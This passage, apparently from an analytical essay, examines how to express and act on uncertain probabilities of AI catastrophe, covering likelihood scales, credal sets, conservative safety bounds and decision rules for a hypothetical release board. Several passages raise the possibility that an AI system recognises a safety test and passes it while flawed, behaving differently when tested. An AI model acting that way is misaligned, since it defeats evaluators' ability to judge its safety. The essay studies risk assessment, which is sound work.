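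The evidence behind the NCSC's judgments is also less open to inspection than the IPCC's. An IPCC chapter has to contain a traceable account of the evidence for its findings. The NCSC draws partly on classified intelligence, so the public knows what its analysts mean by "almost certainly" but often cannot find out why they believe the claim.

A reader who knows one scale can badly misread the other. Someone used to IPCC reports might think the "unlikely" automated attack had anywhere from a negligible to a one-in-three chance, when the analysts meant at least one in four. American intelligence agencies use a third definition, set by Intelligence Community Directive 203, in which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. Anyone designing a common scale for AI would therefore have to choose between conflicting official definitions.

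In the release example, the yardstick classes all three models' estimates, from 0.02 to 0.5 percent per year, as a "remote chance" of catastrophe, along with model C's estimate of 4.9 percent over ten years. The board learns even less from this than it would from the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely". But with equal weights on the models, the safety claim has a two-thirds chance of being true, and the British "likely" is more informative than the IPCC's because it implies at least a 25 percent chance that the claim is false. If the board gave model C a weight of 22 percent instead, the claim would have a 78 percent chance of being true and would fall in a gap between the yardstick's ranges.

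### Proposals to adopt the IPCC's terms

A 2024 proposal calls for AI safety researchers to adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, mainly in position papers and writing for the public. It argues that the terms would mainly help lay readers who are honestly confused, because specialists can work with numbers and people who argue in bad faith will ignore the details. The IPCC's terms are an obvious choice because climate scientists have used and refined them for decades in a field that is just as contentious.

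The strongest objection, which the proposal itself includes, is that AI researchers sometimes discuss probabilities too extreme for the scale to distinguish. If "virtually certain" covers 99 percent and above, the scale has no separate term for 99.9 or 99.99 percent. The suggested solution is to give numerical ranges at the extremes, where precision matters most. Such ranges also suited the board in the release example.

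One refinement is to put the number in brackets after the term every time, as in "likely (75%)" for the chance that two fair coins will not both land heads. Readers would not have to know the convention, and authors would notice when a term commits them to little, as "unlikely (0–33%)" does. This would not help a panel that has no defensible range to give, which is the usual situation for many AI risks. The IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement would suit such a panel better, but the proposal borrows only the likelihood scale.

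Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, uses the IPCC as a model for both procedure and vocabulary. Bommasani argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should run the process of forming consensus because no existing body does this for AI policy. In Bommasani's view, the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence and records consensus that already exists. Bommasani describes the IPCC's calibrated terms as a way to reflect disagreement honestly without forcing an artificial consensus.

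That description fits the agreement rating but not the likelihood scale. Suppose half of a group puts the probability of some harm at 10 percent and the other half at 90. If they average their views and write "about as likely as not", the calibrated term hides how sharply they disagree. The IPCC's rules discourage this by reserving likelihood terms for findings with high confidence, but a conference that borrowed the terms without the rules would lack that safeguard.

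Bommasani wrote before the UN panel took shape and set it aside in a note because its function was unclear and President Trump's remarks at the United Nations had put its role in doubt. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for the panel from older scientific bodies. Its three key recommendations cover independence, a wider range of expertise and new methods for handling large volumes of evidence, but not how to word uncertainty.

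### Whether to adopt a common scale now

A scale is most useful in reports that appear regularly. If the UN panel called some outcome "unlikely" one year and "about as likely as not" the next, governments would know that its judgment had changed. If "may" becomes "could", they cannot tell whether the evidence changed or an editor just chose a different word. The panel also wants its findings to be comparable across regions, which is difficult if readers have to translate an undefined word like "plausible" and decide for themselves what it means.

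Vague words also protect authors from being wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* reports that Bengio advises researchers to avoid any statement that might turn out to be wrong, especially if governments could act on it. This is a sensible warning against overclaiming, but taken literally it favours sentences like "progress could slow or accelerate", which don't help anyone plan because no event can contradict them.

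The first argument for waiting is that the evidence is too thin. This is a good reason not to use likelihood terms for risks such as an engineered pandemic, but it does not count against rating the evidence. On biological misuse, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood, so a likelihood term would have very little evidence behind it. The panel has already judged the evidence in seven areas insufficient for confident conclusions, and it could replace that single category with separate ratings of evidence and agreement. Researchers have few data in some of those areas and conflicting data in others. On jobs, for example, the panel cites relative employment declines of roughly 15 percent among young American workers in exposed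 occupations, and effects near zero in Denmark.

AI also advances faster than the reports are updated. Bengio's team finished the first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI released early results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, task length would grow about three to eight times between annual reports.

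The ordinary wording went out of date as quickly as a probability for "current systems" would have under those conditions, though readers might have trusted a formal term for longer than it deserved. Bengio could not specify in his note which judgments readers should revise. With dated, calibrated findings, he could have listed the ones that the new results affected. Velasco and colleagues argue that technologies like AI need faster reporting cycles than older panels have managed, and the UN panel could publish such revisions in its thematic briefs between annual reports.

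The most serious objection to a single vocabulary is that it would make different kinds of risk look comparable. Investigators can count AI-generated abuse images, while the case for a future loss of control depends partly on theory and laboratory behaviour. Using "medium confidence" for both might suggest that the evidence is equally good, even if it was judged by quite different standards. The IPCC has had this problem across its working groups, even though they all study climate change. An AI panel would have to publish what counts as robust evidence for each type of risk. The 2025 International AI Safety Report shows how much work that would take because, as Bommasani notes, it did not require peer-reviewed sources and left its expert authors to judge source quality by originality, impact and transparency.

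Tucker and colleagues question whether policy needs the probability. They argue that the 2026 incident was a failure of corporate conduct and oversight, that liability for such conduct is already enough reason to act, and that a contested story about catastrophe distracts from it. Their argument is persuasive for harm that has already happened, when a court can ask who failed to take reasonable care. It is less helpful in the release example, where the board has to decide before any harm occurs and the company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

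These objections apply mainly to likelihood terms for broad, undated outcomes. The UN panel could still make a smaller change by rating evidence and agreement for its main findings, explaining each rating, and using likelihood terms only for outcomes with a date and a definition. It could try this in its next annual report, which will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel would have an advantage over the IPCC because its findings do not need UN approval, so government delegations could not bargain over the ratings line by line.

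## Probability intervals and credal sets

The company in the release example can report the range of its three estimates, from 0.0002 to 0.005 per year, as a probability interval instead of averaging them. Mathematically, the interval comes from a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent a state of belief.

### Building the set

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed credal sets from the 1970s onwards. He held that someone may refuse to name a probability after "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary on the available evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Levi required a credal set to contain at least one probability distribution and to be convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. He also required believers who learn something for certain to update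 every member by the ordinary rule of conditional probability. Levi wanted the averages included because each is a possible way of settling the conflict between the original distributions, and someone who suspends judgement should not rule any of them out.

In the release example, the set contains models A, B and C and all their weighted averages. The equal-weight average, which gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.002, is only one of these, so the board no longer has to defend a particular weighting. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define the lower probability of an event as the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability as the largest. For a catastrophe these are 0.0002 and 0.005. For a year without one they are 0.995 and 0.9998, because the lower probability of an event is one minus the upper probability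 of its negation, and vice versa. Including the averages does not change the bounds, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the values being averaged.

Convexity can, however, force a credal set to include distributions that contradict a shared judgment of independence, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) shows. Suppose one team thinks that each of two safeguards fails with probability 1/3, another team thinks 2/3, and both teams treat the failures as independent. A convex set that contains both teams' distributions also contains their equal-weight average, which gives a probability of 5/18 that both safeguards fail. Under that average, each safeguard fails with probability 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. Anyone who wants the failures to be independent under every distribution in the set has to give up convexity.

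An interval can also come from a single team that is sure of its numbers. If two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If the team does not know how the failures are related, the probability that both fail could be anything from zero to 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates would assume independence without evidence, and in model C the safeguards do fail together.

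### Buying and selling prices

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field much of its present form, interpreted lower and upper probabilities as prices. If a ticket pays $1 million when a catastrophe happens within the year, someone whose probability for the catastrophe is exactly 0.002 would buy the ticket at any price below $2,000 and sell it at any price above that. Bruno de Finetti had based his account of probability on fair prices like this $2,000. He assumed that a person who won't buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price.

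Walley dropped that assumption, as the statistician C.A.B. Smith had in 1961. The lower probability is then the most the person would pay for a ticket worth one unit, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for it. With the interval from the release example, the person would pay up to $200 for the million-dollar ticket and sell it for no less than $5,000. They would neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

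The prices have to be coherent. Under the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, a person who accepts two bets separately must also accept them together, and must accept either one at a larger or smaller stake. The person must also take every bet that is sure to win and refuse every bet that is sure to lose. Buying prices satisfy these rules if and only if they are the lower bounds of some set of probability distributions. So anyone who bets coherently but will not quote a single price can be treated as having a credal set.

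Different sets of probabilities can produce the same prices, so the prices do not always determine the set. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) warned that even sets of probabilities may not be informative enough for some purposes, so he also considered models that start from the bets a person finds desirable.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a person may refuse all but extremely favourable bets out of caution, so a wide gap between prices is weak evidence of what they believe. He prefers to make them name one price. Mark Kaplan answers that a person forced to choose a number may say 0.8 without having any reason to choose it. Similarly, if the board asks for a single estimate, somebody will supply one even if they have no reason to choose that number.

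### Confidence intervals and weighted probabilities

A probability interval looks like a confidence interval but means something different. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples, and it usually narrows as the sample grows. The interval that Saeri and colleagues reported around their expert panel's average would shrink if they surveyed more experts with the same spread of opinion. The range from 0.0002 to 0.005 has no percentage attached to it and no preferred midpoint, and adding a fourth team would either leave it unchanged or widen it.

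A credal set is also not a distribution over probabilities. If the board weighted the three models equally and based its decision only on the resulting average of 0.002, it would again be using a point probability.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows how the two approaches differ. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single distribution can justify both choices to someone who maximises expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Assigning probabilities to the possible mixtures does not help, because they average to a single probability for blue. A credal set that gives red 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3 can accommodate both preferences.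 This does not settle whether people ought to choose this way. Some experiments have found the pattern less common than theorists supposed, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein attribute it to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

A wide probability interval can reflect either a lack of evidence or conflicting evidence. A coin that nobody has ever tossed gets an interval of 0 to 1, whereas a coin known to be fair gets exactly 1/2. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias also produce a wide interval, even though each has provided evidence. Teams B and C might likewise both have done months of testing.

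If the evidence is too poor to support 0.002, it may also be too poor to support exactly 0.0002 and 0.005 as endpoints. Using a set of sets, or nested sets of differing reliability, would raise the same question again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the practical reply that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires. The board can at least trace each endpoint to a named model that somebody can inspect.

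It is harder to hold a forecaster to account for an interval than for a single probability. A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters the best expected result only if they report the probability they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no single-number score can do this for imprecise probabilities, though other researchers have proposed weaker standards. A company that reported "between 0 and 1" for every risk would never be wrong, so a regulator could object only that the reports were useless.

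### Learning from trials

Walley's imprecise beta model shows how an interval narrows in the simplest case, a series of trials that each end in success or failure. Suppose the team behind model B hires testers to find out how often an attacker gets past the safeguards. A beta distribution describes uncertainty about the failure rate, and one can think of it as a record of imaginary earlier trials. The prior strength, s, is the number of imaginary trials, and t is the fraction of them in which the safeguards failed. After n real trials with k failures, the expected failure rate is

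(k + s × t) / (n + s)

An analyst with a single prior has to choose a value for t. The imprecise model keeps the prior strength s fixed and allows every t between 0 and 1, so the expected rate runs from k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s). With s = 2 and no failures, the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound is 2 / (n + 2), which falls as n grows.

| Trials without a failure | Lower bound | Upper bound |
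|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 2/42, or about 0.048 |
| 998 | 0 | 2/1,000 = 0.002 |
| 1,998 | 0 | 2/2,000 = 0.001 |

The lower bound stays at zero because a record with no failures is always compatible with perfect safeguards. A single failure in 998 trials would move the interval to between 0.001 and 0.003. The team would then need 2,998 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the upper bound down to 0.001.

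The prior strength is an arbitrary convention, like the choice that troubled the board when it had to average its estimates. With a strength of 1, the team would reach an upper bound of 0.001 after 999 clean trials instead of 1,998. But this choice changes the upper bound by a factor of about two, while models A and C differ by a factor of 25.

An upper bound of 0.001 is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to the expected failure rate. After 1,998 clean trials, the lower probability that the true rate is below 0.001 is only about 59 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes about 4,700 clean trials in total.

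These figures are rates per attempt, but the company's threshold applies to a year of release. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, a failure rate of 0.001 means ten breaches, and the later steps in model B's chain have to prevent those breaches from causing a catastrophe. The company cannot test the yearly claim in the same way, because it would need 1,998 years of release without a catastrophe.

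The calculation assumes that each trial is independent of the others and has the same chance of failure as a real attack. Levi called the statements a person takes for granted their corpus of knowledge, and updating a credal set does not test those statements. Hired testers may be less persistent than criminals, or may all try the same few tricks. The system may also behave differently when it detects a test, as model C's team suspects. If that team is right, the upper bound of 0.002 applies only to the tests, and even a million more tests would not extend it to deployment.

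### The conservative bound

Safety cases often rely on an expert's statement instead of a long run of trials. The expert might say they are 90 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works out how probable a failure could be, given that statement alone.

Let y be the claimed limit on the failure rate and x the remaining doubt, here 0.0001 and 0.1. The expert has not said how their belief is spread above or below the limit, so Bloomfield and colleagues chose the worst arrangement. If the claim is true, the failure rate is as high as the claim allows, namely y. If it is false, the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next use is then

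(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With the expert's figures, this comes to 0.10009. A claim of one failure in 10,000 uses, held with 90 percent confidence, therefore guarantees only that the system fails no more than about once in ten uses. Nearly all of that figure comes from the remaining 10 percent doubt.

Bloomfield and colleagues derived the bound to check a habit they had seen in real safety cases. An engineer who needs to show a failure rate below 0.001 argues with high confidence for 0.0001, and then treats the weaker claim as certain. The bound justifies this only if the engineer is 99.91 percent confident of the stronger claim. For a target of 0.00001, the required confidence exceeds 99.999 percent. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that a real expert would express so much confidence, or that anyone would believe one who did.

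The same problem appeared, less drastically, when they asked 12 specialists to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than 1 percent of demands, but their combined beliefs implied an average failure probability of 1 percent, because they allowed a small chance that the system was much worse.

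The bound may be far too pessimistic, because few systems fail every time. If the expert could also rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the worst case in the example would fall from 0.10009 to about 0.0011. Bloomfield and colleagues accepted that such assumptions were possible but thought them harder to defend. With equal weights on its models, the board is two-thirds confident in its safety claim. That confidence alone limits the probability of catastrophe only to about 33 percent. If the board also assumes that the risk can never exceed model C's estimate, the limit falls to about 0.23 percent, but the whole reduction depends on that assumption.

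Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues continued this work in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, assuming that safety cases will still need expert judgment. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the expert's partial statement with test results. It updates every prior distribution that fits the statement on those results and reports the worst answer. The priors that fit "90 percent sure that the rate is below 0.0001" form a credal set, and the method computes an upper bound over it.

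If the system passes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure drops from 0.10009 to about 0.00014. Before testing, the worst prior put the 10 percent doubt on a system that always fails, and the first success rules that out. The worst prior now puts the doubt on a failure rate of about 0.0011, which is high enough to matter but low enough that 1,000 successes would not be surprising. The imprecise beta model gives an upper bound of about 0.002 for the same trials, and the fourteenfold difference comes from the expert's initial 90 percent confidence. If the expert had no good basis for that figure, the smaller upper bound has no good basis either.

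A full safety case has many linked claims, each with some doubt. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method for assessing probabilistic confidence across such an argument. The method uses the ways engineers break claims into smaller ones.

### Harms that no model includes

Models A, B and C all describe attackers who misuse the system. Suppose the system also writes software for hundreds of hospitals, and a shared flaw in its code shuts down intensive care units. That could kill 1,000 people without any attacker. None of the three models includes this event, so each in effect gives it a probability of zero. Any average of those probabilities is also zero, and conditioning on new evidence cannot raise a probability from zero. The upper probability of 0.005 is therefore only the largest figure among the models considered, and the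 true risk may be higher.

The board could set aside a small probability, ε, for whatever the list omits, and assume the worst about it. This is an ε-contamination model, one of the standard forms of imprecise probability. If u is the upper probability from the listed models, the new upper probability is

(1 − ε) × u + ε

With ε at 1 percent, the upper end of the interval rises from 0.005 to about 0.015. This is the same formula as the conservative bound, with ε as the doubt. Even if the board trusted model A completely within its scope, the total would stay under the threshold only if ε were below about 0.0008. The board would need to be more than 99.9 percent sure that no important route to catastrophe was missing, and it is not obvious what evidence could make it that sure.

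The interval is still useful for comparing the dangers the teams have studied. But the company should publish it with the list of scenarios it covers, because readers who see only the range may think it covers every kind of risk.

### When evidence widens an interval

More information can make a probability interval wider, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it in 2010 with a fair coin and a statement X about which an observer knows nothing. A friend who knows whether X is true writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The friend paints over the coin's original markings so that nobody can tell heads from tails, then tosses it.

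Before looking, the observer gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. The coin lands with "X" showing. If X is true, the coin must have landed heads, and if X is false, it must have landed tails. The probability of heads now equals the probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The interval for heads would have been just as wide if "not X" had been showing. White thought this absurd, because the observer knows in advance that either result will replace 1/2 with an interval of 0 to 1, and a rational person should already hold the opinion that they are certain to hold later.

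Something similar can happen with safety tests. Suppose half of a company's past systems had a certain flaw, so the board gives a new system a probability of 1/2 of having it. A test always detects the flaw if it works, but a flawed system might recognise the test and pass anyway, and the board has no idea how probable that is. If the system passes, the probability of a flaw is zero if the test certainly worked and still 1/2 if it certainly did not, so the board's exact figure becomes an interval from 0 to 1/2. This seems reasonable, because the result may be strong evidence or no evidence. The case is milder than White's, since a failed test would have shown that the system had the flaw.

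Defenders of credal sets make much the same point about the coin. Seeing "X" is irrelevant to heads only for someone who thinks X has a probability of exactly 1/2. James Joyce suggests thinking of a credal set as a committee whose members have different opinions about X. They would agree on the probability of heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, and none of them would have reasoned badly. The two possible final sets also differ, contrary to White's charge that the observer ends up in the same state either way. They give the same interval for heads, but every distribution in one set assigns probability 1 to "X" having landed uppermost, while every distribution in the other assigns it 0.

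The reply shows that dilation is consistent, but it leaves a practical problem. I.J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with a single probability function. Dilation undermines this result, although Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that part of it still holds. A company that had to publish its intervals might prefer to skip a test that could only widen them. A regulator would do better to ask for the test result and the reason for the widening than to reward narrow intervals.

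### When evidence changes nothing

Belief inertia is the opposite problem, in which evidence fails to narrow an interval. Suppose the board starts with an interval of 0 to 1 to include every possible opinion about whether its safety claim is true. It then gets a test result that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who started at 0.5 would move to about 0.91. But someone who started at 0 stays at 0, someone who started at 1 stays at 1, and the opinions in between still fill the whole range. Further results won't narrow the interval either, unless one of them is impossible if the claim is true or impossible if it is false.

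Walley did not see this as a problem. He argued that complete ignorance is a trivial state that nobody should expect to be of much practical use, and that a believer who starts just short of it can learn well. If the board starts with 0.01 to 0.99, two results of this strength raise the lower bound to about 0.50, and five raise it above 0.99. Susanna Rinard concludes that an interval of 0 to 1 is never a legitimate starting point. Another proposal would change the updating rule so that the believer discards members of the set that gave the evidence an extremely low probability.

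Each remedy requires the board to exclude some opinions before it has evidence against them, which is awkward for anyone who adopted credal sets to avoid arbitrary choices. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* raises this objection to the view that the set should contain every probability function compatible with the evidence. He finds that belief inertia is more general than the standard examples suggest. Bradley treats inertia as a major objection but still argues that some imprecise probabilities are better than single ones at combining coherence with learning, and at ignoring irrelevant differences in how someone presents a problem.

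The imprecise beta model's interval also begins at 0 to 1, but the model avoids inertia because its prior strength is fixed. Each prior carries the weight of only two imaginary trials, so real trials soon outweigh them all. If the team allowed a prior with a billion imaginary failures, 1,998 successes would barely affect the upper bound.

A partial form of inertia remains in conservative Bayesian inference. The expert's 10 percent doubt could all fall on failure rates just above 0.0001, which tests can hardly distinguish from rates just below it. In the worst case, the expert's confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 therefore stays at 90 percent after any number of clean trials, even though the bound on the probability of failure keeps falling. Those trials can help a safety case that needs a low probability of failure, but one that needs 99 percent confidence in the exact claim would require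 a stronger initial statement from the expert.

### Sets and ranges in AI research

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses a set of hypotheses about how the world works to check each action an AI system is about to take. The guardrail searches for a hypothesis that is plausible given the data and predicts a high probability of harm from the action. That probability serves as an upper bound on the risk, and the guardrail can reject the action if the bound is too high. A dangerous hypothesis can therefore affect the decision even when averaging across hypotheses might give it little weight. The bound is guaranteed only if the set includes the true hypothesis, so the guardrail could miss a harm that none of the hypotheses describes.

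Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses do not include the exact truth. The agent holds a set of evaluations that resembles a credal set, with an extra term that keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans. It picks the action with the best worst-case expected value, which is one of several rules for deciding with a set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept version, for simple repeated choices.

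In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, that arm also carried a chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000 points. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a conventional Bayesian agent that put the probability of a risky world at 1 percent suffered a catastrophic loss in 65 percent of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to risky worlds, suffered one in 4 percent of runs. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior matched the infra-Bayesian agent exactly.

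Where the protection was not needed, it reduced the agent's reward. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible policy, was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Aryal and colleagues had supplied both agents with hypotheses for safe and risky worlds, so the experiment tested what happens when an agent badly misjudges a danger it knows about. The theory is motivated by dangers missing from the agent's hypotheses, which the experiment did not test.

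*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses credal sets to describe the patterns of test results that a regulator considers unacceptable, rather than anyone's beliefs. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its system performs in tests. The regulator wants every compliant developer to expect a profit and every non-compliant one to expect to lose money and stay away. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can achieve this if and only if the unacceptable patterns form a credal set, meaning a set that is closed and convex.

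An invented example shows why convexity matters. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 15 percent for any group of users. One model errs on 20 percent of queries from group 1 and none from group 2, and another does the reverse, so each model breaks the rule. A developer that chooses between them at random for every query has an error rate of 10 percent for both groups, which meets the rule. Singh and colleagues treat this as a loophole because neither model has improved. One could reply that the developer has met the rule as written, since users in each group do face an error rate below the limit.

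Singh and colleagues point out that the difficulty is common, because regulators like checklists. A developer fails a checklist if it fails any one item, so the set of failures is the union of the sets for each item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. The regulator can fix this by also banning every mixture of unacceptable patterns, but that excludes some compliant developers. The theory also assumes that developers respond to expected profit and that test results reveal the harm. It would help less with a catastrophe that no ordinary sample of tests would contain.

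Risk modellers have started to publish ranges for particular threats. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each splits an attack into steps, much as model B does, and combines estimates from human experts and from language models that simulate experts. The calculation repeatedly draws random values from those estimates and reports the spread of the results. The spread gives far more information than a single figure, but it comes from one combined distribution, whose average is again a point probability. To obtain a credal set, the modellers would have to run the calculation separately for each expert, or for each rival assumption about how the attack works, and publish the lowest and highest results without weighting them.

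## Making decisions with a set of probabilities

A board that has a lowest and a highest estimate of the risk still has to decide whether to release the model. If it had a single probability, it could choose the option with the best expected value. A credal set gives each option a range of expected values, and these ranges can overlap, so the board needs a rule for choosing between the options.

### The threshold test

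The simplest test compares the probability interval with the risk threshold. If the whole interval lies below the threshold, the risk is acceptable under every distribution in the credal set, and the system passes. If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the system fails. In the release example, the threshold of 0.001 falls inside the interval from 0.0002 to 0.005, so the test is inconclusive and the board needs a further rule.

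The board could require the upper probability to be below the threshold, which would block the release and put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. Or it could require only the lower probability to be below the threshold, which would allow the release and put the burden on whoever wants a restriction, as Narayanan and Kapoor would. The board could also ask for more evidence, but that would keep the model off the market in the meantime.

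A pass or a fail also ignores the benefits of release and any alternatives the company has. Suppose a year of full release is worth 1 and a catastrophe does harm of 1,000 in the same units, which is the ratio behind the threshold of 0.001. Suppose too that the company could sell access only to customers it has vetted. This limited release would bring 0.6 of the benefit and a tenth of the risk. If p is the yearly probability of catastrophe under full release, the expected values are

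full release: 1 − 1000p

limited release: 0.6 − 1000 × p/10 = 0.6 − 100p

holding back: 0

| Option | Model A (p = 0.0002) | Model B (p = 0.0008) | Model C (p = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.8 | 0.2 | −4 |
| Limited release | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The yearly risk of limited release runs from 0.00002 to 0.0005, so this option passes the threshold test outright. It is also the best option under either average, so the earlier dispute over averages doesn't affect the decision. With the arithmetic mean of 0.002, full release is worth −1 and limited release 0.4. With the geometric mean of 0.00093, full release is worth 0.07 and limited release about 0.51.

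### Four decision rules

Each expected value is linear in p, so its minimum and maximum lie at the two ends of the interval. The board needs only the figures for models A and C to find them.

Under maximin expected utility, the board ranks the options by their lowest expected value. These are −4 for full release, 0.1 for limited release and 0 for holding back, so it chooses limited release. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also takes account of the best case. The board gives the worst case a weight w between 0 and 1, and the best case the rest:

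full release: −4w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 4.8w

limited release: 0.1w + 0.58(1 − w) = 0.58 − 0.48w

Full release comes out ahead only if 4.32w is less than 0.22, which requires the weight w on the worst case to be below about 5 percent. When w is 1, the Hurwicz rule is the same as maximin.

E-admissibility and maximality can each allow more than one option. Isaac Levi calls an option E-admissible if it is the best choice under at least one distribution in the set. Full release is best when 1 − 1000p exceeds 0.6 − 100p, which happens when p is below 0.4/900, or about 0.00044. Limited release is best from there up to 0.006. Holding back is best only when p is above 0.006, and the interval contains no such values. Full and limited release are therefore both E-admissible.

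Under maximality, the board rejects an option only if a single other option has a higher expected value under every distribution. Limited release beats holding back by at least 0.1 throughout the interval. The expected value of full release minus that of limited release is 0.4 − 900p, which falls from 0.22 to −4.1 across the interval, so neither is better throughout. The board again rejects holding back and keeps both full and limited release.

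The two rules agree here, but *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which they differ. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. Among the bets on offer, one pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, one pays the reverse, one pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and one pays 2.35 for certain. Whatever the probability of heads, at least one of the three uncertain bets has a higher expected value than 2.35, so the certain payment is not E-admissible. But no single bet beats it across the whole range, so maximality permits it, and maximin selects it. Troffaes takes this as a reason to favour E-admissibility, because someone who chose at random, taking the second bet with a probability of 20 percent and the third with 80 percent, would have an expected payment of 2.4 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

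Under E-admissibility or maximality, more precise evidence can shorten the list of acceptable options but never lengthen it. Maximin usually yields one option even in complete ignorance. A board told only that limited release is the maximin choice would not know whether its analysts had narrowed the risk down or knew almost nothing about it.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every distribution, and all reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one distribution. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, criticizes each rule beyond these shared features. Suppose nobody knows a coin's bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if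 the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a penny whatever happens. With a fair coin, the second bet wins the pound only about once in a thousand times. Yet it is better by a penny if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit it. Maximin requires it, because its lowest expected value is a penny and the first bet's is zero.

Levi suggested using maximin to choose among the E-admissible options, which leads to limited release in the release example. Bradley objects that, under this combination, adding an option that nobody takes can change the choice between two others. Suppose one bet on the coin of unknown bias pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays £3 for certain. Both are E-admissible, and maximin selects the £3. Now add a bet that loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails. At every probability, one of the two uncertain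 bets is worth more than £3, so the certain payment is no longer E-admissible, and maximin selects the £10 bet over the new one. A company could deliberately change a board's decision in this way by adding an option the board would not choose.

Bradley also considers a rule based on regret, the gap between an option's expected value and that of the best option under the same distribution. The largest regret is 4.1 for full release, 0.22 for limited release and 0.8 for holding back, so limited release does best again. He concludes that none of the rules is entirely satisfactory. Someone can safely reject an option if another does better under every distribution, but an option that passes this test may still be a poor choice.

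In the release example, the board can decide without resolving these disputes. Every rule excludes holding back, and full release is the single best option only if the board almost entirely ignores model C. Limited release is a reasonable choice if the figures in the table are right.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts start with a proposed plan, rather than with agreed probabilities, and look for the conditions in which it would fail. They run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, then search the results for the combinations of assumptions that best separate failures from successes. They revise the plan to cope with those combinations and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well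 across many plausible futures, even if other plans would do better in some of them.

The case for limited release depends on the company's assumption that vetting customers would cut the risk to a tenth. If vetting cuts the risk by a factor of f, limited release is worth 0.6 − 1000p/f.

| Risk under limited release | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
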